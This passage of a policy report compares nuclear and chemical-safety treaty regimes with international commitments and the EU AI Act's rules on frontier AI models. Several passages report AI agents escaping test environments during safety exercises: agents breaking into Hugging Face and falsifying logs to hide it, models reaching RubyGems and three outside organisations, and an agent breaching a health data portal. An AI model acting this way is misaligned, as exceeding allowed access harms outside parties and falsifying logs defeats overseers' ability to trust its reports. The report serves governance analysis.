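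National authorities still decide whether a plant is safe enough, and the directive does not prescribe tank thickness or valve design, but it gives them specific thresholds and inspection intervals to work from. A site with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine falls under the basic duties, and one with at least 25 tonnes must also produce a full safety report and an internal emergency plan. Inspectors should visit the more hazardous sites every year and the others every three years, unless the authorities have drawn up an inspection programme based on a systematic appraisal of the risks.

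It also defines the accidents that governments must report to the Commission. These include any accident that involves a dangerous substance and causes a death, and any that releases at least 5 per cent of the quantity that puts a site in the upper category. The reporting threshold for chlorine would be 1.25 tonnes. A similar definition for nuclear safety would have to replace phrases such as "large radioactive releases" with numbers.

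The directive covers about 12,000 sites in the EU, and governments usually report at most a few dozen major accidents a year. The rate is low, but there are enough accidents to learn from. These figures do not show how many accidents the directive has prevented, because the definition of a major accident and the list of sites have changed, governments may not report every case, and heavy industry has moved or modernised for other reasons. Countries also adopted the directive at nearly the same time, which leaves no obvious group of similar European plants outside it for comparison.

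Following a procedure does not guarantee safety. In September 2001 an ammonium nitrate explosion killed about 30 people at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse that was already subject to the strictest category of duties under the Seveso directive. Legislators amended the directive in 2003 to cover more kinds and smaller quantities of the chemical. This correction would have been slower under a treaty that every party had to ratify.

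### Where nuclear safety fits

The table compares the four fields with nuclear safety. "Central authority" means a European body that can make decisions about individual ships, products, companies or plants. The Commission's general power to sue governments does not count.

| Field | Precision of standards | Trade or market pressure | Central authority | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | High; detailed conventions and fixed inspection intervals | Strong, towards compliance; ports can detain or ban ships | Weak; an agency runs the database and visits states | Many inspections and detentions; effect on accidents not isolated |
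| Aviation | High; detailed technical codes | Strong, towards uniform rules; makers want one certificate | Strong; an agency certifies and can ground aircraft | Uneven adoption replaced by common law; effect on accidents unclear |
| Banking | Very high; numerical requirements | Strong, towards weaker rules; business can move abroad | Strong for supervising large banks, but bound by EU law | Exemptions and delays, though banks hold more capital than before 2008 |
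| Industrial accidents | Moderate; quantities fixed, engineering left open | Weak | None | Low rate of reported accidents; no comparison group |
| Nuclear safety | Low in the directive, higher in voluntary reference levels | Weak | None | Better documented regulation; effect on plant safety unclear |

Nuclear safety most resembles the industrial accident regime. Both deal with fixed sites that national authorities license and inspect, and both rely on directives that the Commission can enforce only against governments. A country can turn away a dangerous tanker or an unsafe airline, but it has no such power over a reactor in a neighbouring country. Austria therefore lacked this leverage in its long dispute over the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín.

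The order of events was different, since the CNS came before the nuclear directive and the Helsinki convention came after Seveso. The more important difference is that Seveso's requirements are more precise. A court or a neighbouring government can check whether a chemical site holds 25 tonnes of chlorine and whether it has a safety report, while the nuclear directive leaves regulators to decide what is "reasonably practicable".

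On technical detail, nuclear safety is closer to aviation before 2003, because countries have adopted WENRA's reference levels unevenly, as they did the Joint Aviation Requirements. Aircraft makers and airlines had a strong commercial reason to want a single authority, but a power company that runs a reactor in Slovakia gains little from having its licence recognised in Spain. National nuclear regulators also would accept a directive only if they kept their powers.

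Numerical safety limits for nuclear plants would make the European directive easier to enforce, but banking suggests they could also bring pressure for exemptions, because owners of old plants and their governments would know exactly what compliance cost. Ministers already softened the 2008 nuclear proposal before adopting it, though the wording was so general that nobody could calculate how much safety they had given up. The pressure would probably be weaker than in banking because a reactor cannot move abroad, but it could still be considerable where a country depended on old plants for much of its electricity.

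## International commitments on AI that could serve as the convention

The EU legislated on AI before any treaty on the subject was in force, as it had done with chemical accidents. Since 2023, governments and companies have made international commitments on frontier AI, nearly all voluntary.

To do for AI what the CNS did for reactors, one of these commitments would need four features of that treaty: duties aimed at severe accidents, regular national reports, review by other governments, and membership that includes the states with the technology. For frontier AI, those states are the ones that host the leading developers, above all the United States and China.

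### The Council of Europe convention

The AI agreement most similar to the CNS in legal form comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which deals with the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in September 2024. Like the CNS, it would legally bind states but leave them wide discretion, and it has no court or inspectorate of its own.

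The Council of Europe's convention (2024) is worded as loosely as the CNS, and repeatedly requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures" without specifying them. Article 16, the most relevant to safety, calls for measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, in proportion to how severe and likely the harm is. These must include monitoring and documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. Each party must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Article 26 requires independent national oversight with enough powers, expertise and resources, much as Article 8 of the CNS does for nuclear regulators.

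The duties concern harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government could therefore apply Article 16 extensively to welfare offices that use AI to assess claims, without examining whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A catastrophe would violate people's rights, so a willing government could interpret the article to cover catastrophic risks. The preamble encourages parties to consider wider risks, including those to human health, but this creates no duty.

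Article 3 also excludes much of what matters most in frontier AI. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. The CNS similarly excludes military reactors, but these are separate machines from civil ones, whereas an army and an insurance company can use the same AI model.

The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless they are tested in ways that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Yet models can do damage before they are released. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that in 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. A government could argue that the convention applies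 to such an exercise because the testing was risky, but it would have to show a link to rights or democracy when the obvious damage was to a company's computers.

The Council of Europe's AI convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, including frontier developers that sell to the public, a government must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Overheid.nl), shows three declarations. Norway will apply the principles to private companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. In every case the treaty binds the state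 or the EU, and companies have duties only under national or EU law.

Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report to a Conference of the Parties on how it applies the convention to public bodies and companies. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, help to settle disputes and hold public hearings, which would make it more open than the CNS meetings. But the conference has no fixed timetable, and the articles on the conference and on reporting do not require a government to answer another's questions about its report. The CNS guarantees each party a chance to discuss the other parties' reports and ask for clarification. The conference could probably add a similar review itself, because it decides the process for the reports. Much of the CNS review also rests on guidelines that the parties can change without amending that treaty.

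### Signatures without ratifications

The convention is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, followed by a wait of at least three months, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. As of that October date, the convention could take effect in February 2027 at the earliest.

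The Convention on Nuclear Safety could not enter into force until a minimum number of states with nuclear reactors had ratified it. The AI convention has no similar requirement for countries with frontier developers. It could enter into force with the EU, Iceland, Moldova, San Marino and Uruguay, and the last four have no frontier developer.

The United States signed the convention in September 2024, under President Biden. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that President Trump has since said the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Ratification is therefore unlikely while he is in office. China took no part in drafting the convention. It could join only after the treaty takes effect, and only if the Council of Europe invites it and every party consents.

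### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are much closer to the CNS in subject. Sixteen companies made them in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, and four more joined later. The signatories include both American and Chinese developers, while few agreements between governments on AI include both countries.

Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models, to define thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. These promises are far more specific than anything in Article 16 of the Council of Europe convention. The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

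About three fifths of the companies had published frameworks by roughly that date. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It compared their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protections against theft of the model, and conditions for halting development, among other things. The comparison shows which companies published a framework and roughly what each one covers, but not whether the companies followed them. Each company also set its own thresholds, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks.

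*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' conduct against an earlier set of promises, made to the Biden White House in 2023. It used a detailed rubric and only public information. The average company earned about half the available points, and 11 earned none for securing their models against theft. Some low scores may reflect secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public. But another government that had to rely on what companies chose to publish would face the same difficulty.

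The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, produced a voluntary declaration and did not make the Seoul promises binding. The new company commitments announced there mainly concern data on how people use AI and the testing of models in more languages.

### The Hiroshima reports and the White House accord

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima process has a standard form of reporting. In October 2023 the G7 countries, then chaired by Japan, published its voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, including testing for serious risks before and after release. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened a reporting framework in which developers answer a common questionnaire on subjects such as risk evaluation, security and internal governance.

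Twenty organisations reported in the first round in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The code has no list of signatories, so there is no way to calculate a compliance rate. The twenty also included much smaller organisations, so the total is a poor guide to how much of frontier AI development the reports cover.

The answers are public and follow a common outline, which makes them the closest AI equivalent to the national reports under the CNS. But companies write them about themselves, and the OECD publishes them without checking their accuracy. No government has to read the answers or explain how it supervises the companies on its territory.

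The most recent company promises are purely American. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. An external auditor could learn more than a questionnaire reveals, but the accord is voluntary and foreign governments have no part in it.

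Voluntary promises can still improve safety. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on the history of aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry initiatives can serve an important function, because companies have expertise and resources that help with new risks. But companies in both of those industries also answer to national authorities that can ground an aircraft or close a plant.

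### The network of government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models, and in November 2024 these institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the work better, since members mostly compare ways of testing models and run joint exercises.

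This resembles the early work of WENRA, the Western European nuclear regulators' association, whose members could write what they agreed into binding national rules. Most AI institutes cannot make binding rules, and they generally test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

The network's members examine models and testing methods, but they do not review one another's supervision of developers. If the American institute lost half its staff, its partners would probably notice in the next joint exercise, but the network has no procedure for asking the US government to explain. China is not a member, so the network could not serve as a forum for the two leading countries in AI.

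### The United States and China

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, those two governments instead announced a dialogue with each other on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Neither text sets out a legal duty. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

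The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aims more fully in a speech in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that they would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet President Xi Jinping. If officials do exchange testing methods, this would be the closest the two countries have come to the technical part of a CNS review.

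The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced little in writing. Xi called for more coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. It is also unclear whether the officials in charge of the dialogue met separately in November.

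Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Even the Helsinki Final Act, which was voluntary, had an agreed text that other governments could hold its signatories to.

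Governments agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents years before they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS). The same order would make sense for AI, since it is easier for governments to promise a warning than to let a rival examine how they supervise their own companies.

Even warnings between governments depend on national law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system unintentionally launching a cyberattack that closes a hospital.

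The dialogue is unlikely to grow into a peer review soon. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, suggested that the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations can support. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. A useful review would require each government to describe how its leading companies test and secure their best models, and both have strong reasons to keep much of that from a competitor. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

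### How the commitments compare

The table sets the six arrangements against the four features of the CNS.

| Arrangement | Who is committed | Duties on catastrophic risk | Reports by governments | Review by other states | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States, in law once it takes effect | Only in general terms | Yes | Possible but not required | US signed but has not ratified; China outside |
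| Seoul commitments | Companies, voluntarily | Yes, with thresholds each company sets | No | No | Companies from both |
| Hiroshima code | Companies, voluntarily | Partly | No; companies report | No | US companies take part; China is not in the G7 |
| Network of institutes | Government bodies, voluntarily | None; joint testing only | No | No; members compare tests | US a member; China not |
| US–China dialogue | States, politically | None; talks and planned warnings | No | No formal review | Both |
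| White House accord | Companies, voluntarily | Internal controls and audits | No | No | US companies only |

The Council of Europe convention comes closest overall to serving as the convention, because it is the only one of these commitments that would bind states and require them to report. Its main weaknesses are its membership and its subject. The subject would be easier to fix, since the parties could agree to include frontier developers' safety frameworks in their reports. However, this would not bring in China or persuade the US Senate to approve the treaty.

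### No counterpart to the IAEA standards

Governments that review one another also need a shared idea of good practice. Nuclear regulators have the IAEA standards, but reviewers of AI supervision would have much less guidance. The *International AI Safety Report*, with contributions from 33 countries, summarises the science but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not specify how much risk from a frontier model is acceptable.

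Some of the difficulty is technical. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that researchers did not yet know how to design valid, reliable and comprehensive tests of AI models. Rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's score. The UK's AI Security Institute has stated that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

Even a reliable score can be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Two governments could therefore get the same result from the same test and disagree about whether the developer should have released the model.

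There is also no agreement on which models an international standard should cover. Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but their lowest thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Testing may well have improved since that review appeared in early 2025, but governments would still have to agree to use a better test before it became a common standard.

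### No duty to answer for a developer

VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If Australian officials wanted to know how OpenAI had tested the agent and what US authorities had done to check, they could ask the company, ask the US government through diplomatic channels, or contact American colleagues in the network of institutes. None of the six arrangements would oblige the US government to reply. Australia has not signed the Council of Europe convention, and the convention requires parties to exchange information only "as appropriate".

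Australia can put a written question to the United States about the safety of a particular reactor, because both belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS). Australia can expect a written reply before the review meeting, since the parties answer nearly all such questions, though not always with much substance.

A similar procedure for AI would need both a forum and governments with the legal power to obtain information from developers. The US nuclear regulator can answer a question about a reactor because American law lets it inspect the plant and demand the operator's records. A government that depends on what an AI developer chooses to disclose may not know the answer to a similar question.

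## How binding AI law in the European Union divides the work

The European Commission has more legal power over frontier developers than any of those six arrangements provides. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, test the models and impose fines. The Act works very differently from the Nuclear Safety Directive.

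### A regulation that came before the treaty

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. It also mostly stops countries from setting stricter rules of their own. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) describes the Act's rules as "generally based on full harmonisation", so a government generally cannot require extra tests before a company offers an AI model to its citizens. The nuclear directive only sets a minimum. It is legally based on Euratom's duty to protect health, while the AI Act is based mainly on the EU's power to remove obstacles to trade between its members, such as 27 different sets of AI rules.

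The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024. The EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September. When the EU Council approved the EU's ratification in April 2026, it decided that the EU would implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. Joining the convention therefore gave companies no new duties. The EU Council noted that the convention and the Act largely coincide.

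The EU is to join the convention without its member states. The Council reasoned that it could affect common European rules, which gives the EU the sole right to conclude it. By contrast, both Euratom and its member states joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), and the Court of Justice had to work out which powers each held.

This arrangement makes it harder for the AI convention to take effect. The three Council of Europe members that must ratify it have to come from the 19 outside the EU, because the 27 EU countries do not plan to join separately. The arrangement could also weaken any later peer review. Each EU country presents its own nuclear report in Vienna, but the EU would presumably submit a single report on AI, so other governments might never learn that one country's authority is weak. The EU wants 27 votes in the convention's conference. If it cannot get them, the Council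 of the EU wants the Commission to propose that member states join as well.

### Which models face the strictest rules

The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most powerful models and could cause widespread harm, for instance to public health or security.

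The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a hundred times the level at which the Commission treats a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A company can easily tell whether its model exceeds the threshold, much as a chemical plant's operator can tell whether the plant holds 25 tonnes of chlorine. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, because engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from less of it. The power to designate models below the threshold partly makes up for this.

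A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 then imposes four main duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole EU;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies;
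- protect the model, and the computers it runs on, against theft and attack.

The Act lets an AI developer release a model without a licence once the developer believes it has met its duties. The Commission can object only if it finds a problem, and by then millions of people may be using the model. The operator of a nuclear plant, by contrast, must convince its regulator that the plant is safe before loading fuel.

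### The Code of Practice

Phrases such as "assess and mitigate" are about as vague as the language of the CNS. Most of the detail comes from a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, which the Act lets companies use to show that they comply.

Work on the Code began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups (Agence Europe, *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*). The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Chief nuclear regulators had decades of experience in licensing plants when they wrote the equivalent detail, WENRA's reference levels, but nobody had comparable experience of regulating frontier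 models.

The chapter makes the Act's duties much more specific. For example, a developer that signs it must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A court could check compliance with these deadlines far more easily than with the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

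By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list. Many of the signatories are small firms to which the safety chapter does not apply, so which companies signed matters more than how many did.

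Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the duties in the Act either way. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have judged the Code adequate, so a signatory can show compliance by following it. A company that refuses to sign must prove in another way that it meets the same duties. The Code therefore has more legal weight than WENRA's voluntary reference levels.

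The Code protects its signatories only partly, because under Article 55 a company would have to comply with a formal European standard to gain a legal presumption that it complies with the law.

### From a promise in Seoul to a duty in Europe

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 later acquired legal force in Europe without a treaty. The EU adopted the AI Act a few weeks later, but the Act does not mention such frameworks, and its Article 55 requires only that companies assess and mitigate the risks. The Code added the detail a year later. Its chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to write a safety and security framework that defines levels of risk and says which are acceptable. They must review the framework at least once a year and give the AI Office access to it. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

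The content closely resembles the Seoul promise. Under that promise, if a company released a model above its own limit, other signatories could only complain. The Commission could now treat such a release as evidence of a breach of Article 55 and fine the company. The framework reached companies without passing through national law or a licence, a much shorter route than the nuclear one.

One remaining weakness is that each company chooses its own limits, although the AI Office can challenge limits that are too lenient. The Seoul companies promised to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code requires a public summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

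### Who supervises what

The European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that an employer buys to sort job applications. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a third supervisor, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees systems that EU institutions use.

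The boundary is hard to draw when one company makes both a model and the product built on it. A chatbot is an AI system, but its faults may come from the model underneath. The original Act already gave the AI Office power over such products "to avoid overlapping competences", according to its preamble (SpringLex, 2024).

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, strengthened the AI Office's central role. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the Office now has exclusive responsibility where the model and the system come from the same company or group. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. But if a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on another company's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model.

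The same law postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, which national authorities will mostly enforce. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, will follow in August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Commission originally proposed tying the delay to the readiness of technical standards. The EU had set the original start date before anyone had written the details companies needed. The rules for general-purpose models kept their timetable, probably in part because the Code was already a year old.

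Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. A year later, the Commission warned that enforcement would depend on governments designating the authorities properly and giving them enough resources. The Commission did not say in its announcement how many states had met the deadline, but the warning suggests that some had not finished. A government can fall behind on this part of the Act much as it can on a directive, and the Commission's remedy is the same infringement procedure.

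### The first months of enforcement

The duties on new models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The AI Office instead held technical discussions with developers, which it still calls its "first tool of choice" for checking compliance.

The European Commission used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken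 part in the informal discussions.

A company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU or withdraw it. Fines for breaching the model rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million.

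The Commission can impose such a fine by its own decision, and the company can then challenge it in the Court of Justice. A fine under the nuclear directive, by contrast, could take about ten years. Speed is probably the greatest practical advantage of binding companies directly, although nobody yet knows how long an AI case will take.

The most serious cases so far concern AI agents that attacked outside organisations while their developers were testing them. They include the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the Commission asks developers whether their models run in environments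 the models cannot break out of.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, it had not opened formal proceedings in its most prominent cases or fined either company. This is not slow for an investigation of this size, but the fines remain untested.

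An earlier incident shows how much the AI Office depends on developers to report their own failures. In May 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, an online store of software packages. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission had no power to punish a breach until August. OpenAI had also signed the Code, but that did not ensure it would report the incident.

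The AI Office has few people for this work. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put its staff at about 125 in October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had earlier said it had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare reports that the think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. A panel of 60 independent scientists helps the office but cannot replace full-time investigators.

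Foreign export controls can delay the EU's testing of a model even if the EU hires more staff. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. A European statute can require a company to provide access to its model, but the company must also obey the government of the country where it is based.

### Models that escape during testing

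The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the Act covers a model before its release. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot act over an accident in a laboratory. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that applying its powers to unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation.

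The Commission maintains that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives it a good argument, because it covers risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. A company could hardly assess the risks of development without considering what might go wrong in tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would let the Commission criticise the company's precautions without claiming to regulate research itself.

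Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, have argued that the current rules do not cover testing and leave Europeans unprotected. But Benifei told Soares that the AI Office has strong powers over models on the market. The EU's own declaration under the Council of Europe convention does not help the Commission much, because it refers to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems but not to developing them.

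The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether the Act covers an attack during testing. It could interpret the Act by its purpose, as it did the Euratom Treaty in 2002, and find that protecting the public from a model's systemic risks requires taking such an attack into account. But it would first have to deal with the Act's express exclusion, which had no equivalent in the Euratom Treaty.

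Even after a clear victory, the Commission's strongest measure, removing a model from the European market, would have little effect on a model that exists only on a developer's computers in California. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a company can also say it has shut down the model and switched to another. He suggested restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem, which would address the danger more directly than a sales ban.

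### Central and national supervision compared

| | Nuclear Safety Directive | AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Member states | Companies |
| Stricter national rules | Allowed | Generally excluded |
| Permission before operation | National licence | None; the company notifies the Commission |
| Supervisor | National regulator | AI Office, part of the Commission |
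| Source of technical detail | National rules and WENRA's reference levels | Code of Practice |
| Commission's main sanction | Sues the government | Fines the company or restricts the model |
| Outside review of the supervisor | International peer review every ten years | No compulsory peer review |

The best argument for a central supervisor is that there are few frontier developers and few people who can examine their models. If each of the 27 member states had its own team, the teams would compete for the same specialists and test the same models. A model usually has the same weaknesses in Slovakia as in Spain, whereas the two countries' reactors need different inspections.

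Central supervision by the AI Office also stops developers from choosing a lenient regulator by moving to another member state. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, the authority in the country of a company's main European office leads cross-border cases. Many large American technology firms have that office in Ireland, and other authorities have complained that the Irish regulator acted too slowly.

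Being close to the site matters much more for supervising nuclear plants than for supervising frontier AI developers. An inspector who visits a plant regularly learns how its staff work and can see whether they have repaired a pump. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, far from any European authority, so the EU lost little by supervising them from Brussels. Local knowledge matters more for supervising how organisations use AI. An official who investigates a hospital's triage software may need to speak to the nurses and understand the national health system, and the Act leaves such cases to national authorities.

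Central supervision of frontier models was also easier for governments to accept. Hardly any government had a regulator for these models when the EU negotiated the AI Act, so the AI Office took little power from them, whereas national nuclear regulators had powers to protect. Aviation needed a long transition from national authorities to a central agency, but supervision of frontier models was central from the start.

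Concentrating supervision in the AI Office creates a risk that the nuclear system avoids. If one country's nuclear regulator is weak, the others still work, and their experts may discover the problem in a peer review. If the AI Office lacks staff or political support, all 27 countries lose protection at once, and no review by foreign experts is required. The Court can overturn the Office's decisions, but it is much less useful when the Office fails to make one.

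The AI Office would also struggle to meet European law's standard of independence for nuclear regulators, which must be separate from anyone who promotes nuclear energy. The Office is part of the European Commission, which wants Europe to use more AI and negotiates trade with the United States. The Office's lead scientific adviser is responsible for supporting work on innovation and adoption as well as testing. The Commission is in a similar position to an energy ministry that houses its country's nuclear regulator, though this does not prove that the AI Office favours developers.

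Benifei has called for the AI Office to have operational independence and more resources. President Trump has put pressure on the office by accusing the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A small national authority might find such pressure even harder to resist than the Commission does, so the need for independence is a better reason to move the AI Office out of the Commission than to divide its work among member states.

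### Other regions

The EU appears to be the only regional organisation with a general and binding law on AI. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024. The African Union adopted a continental strategy the same year, which encourages its members to develop their own laws but creates no duties for companies. Neither organisation has a body like the European Commission that could fine a developer, so even binding rules would have to rely mainly on national authorities for enforcement.

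## Whether the nuclear sequence would suit frontier AI

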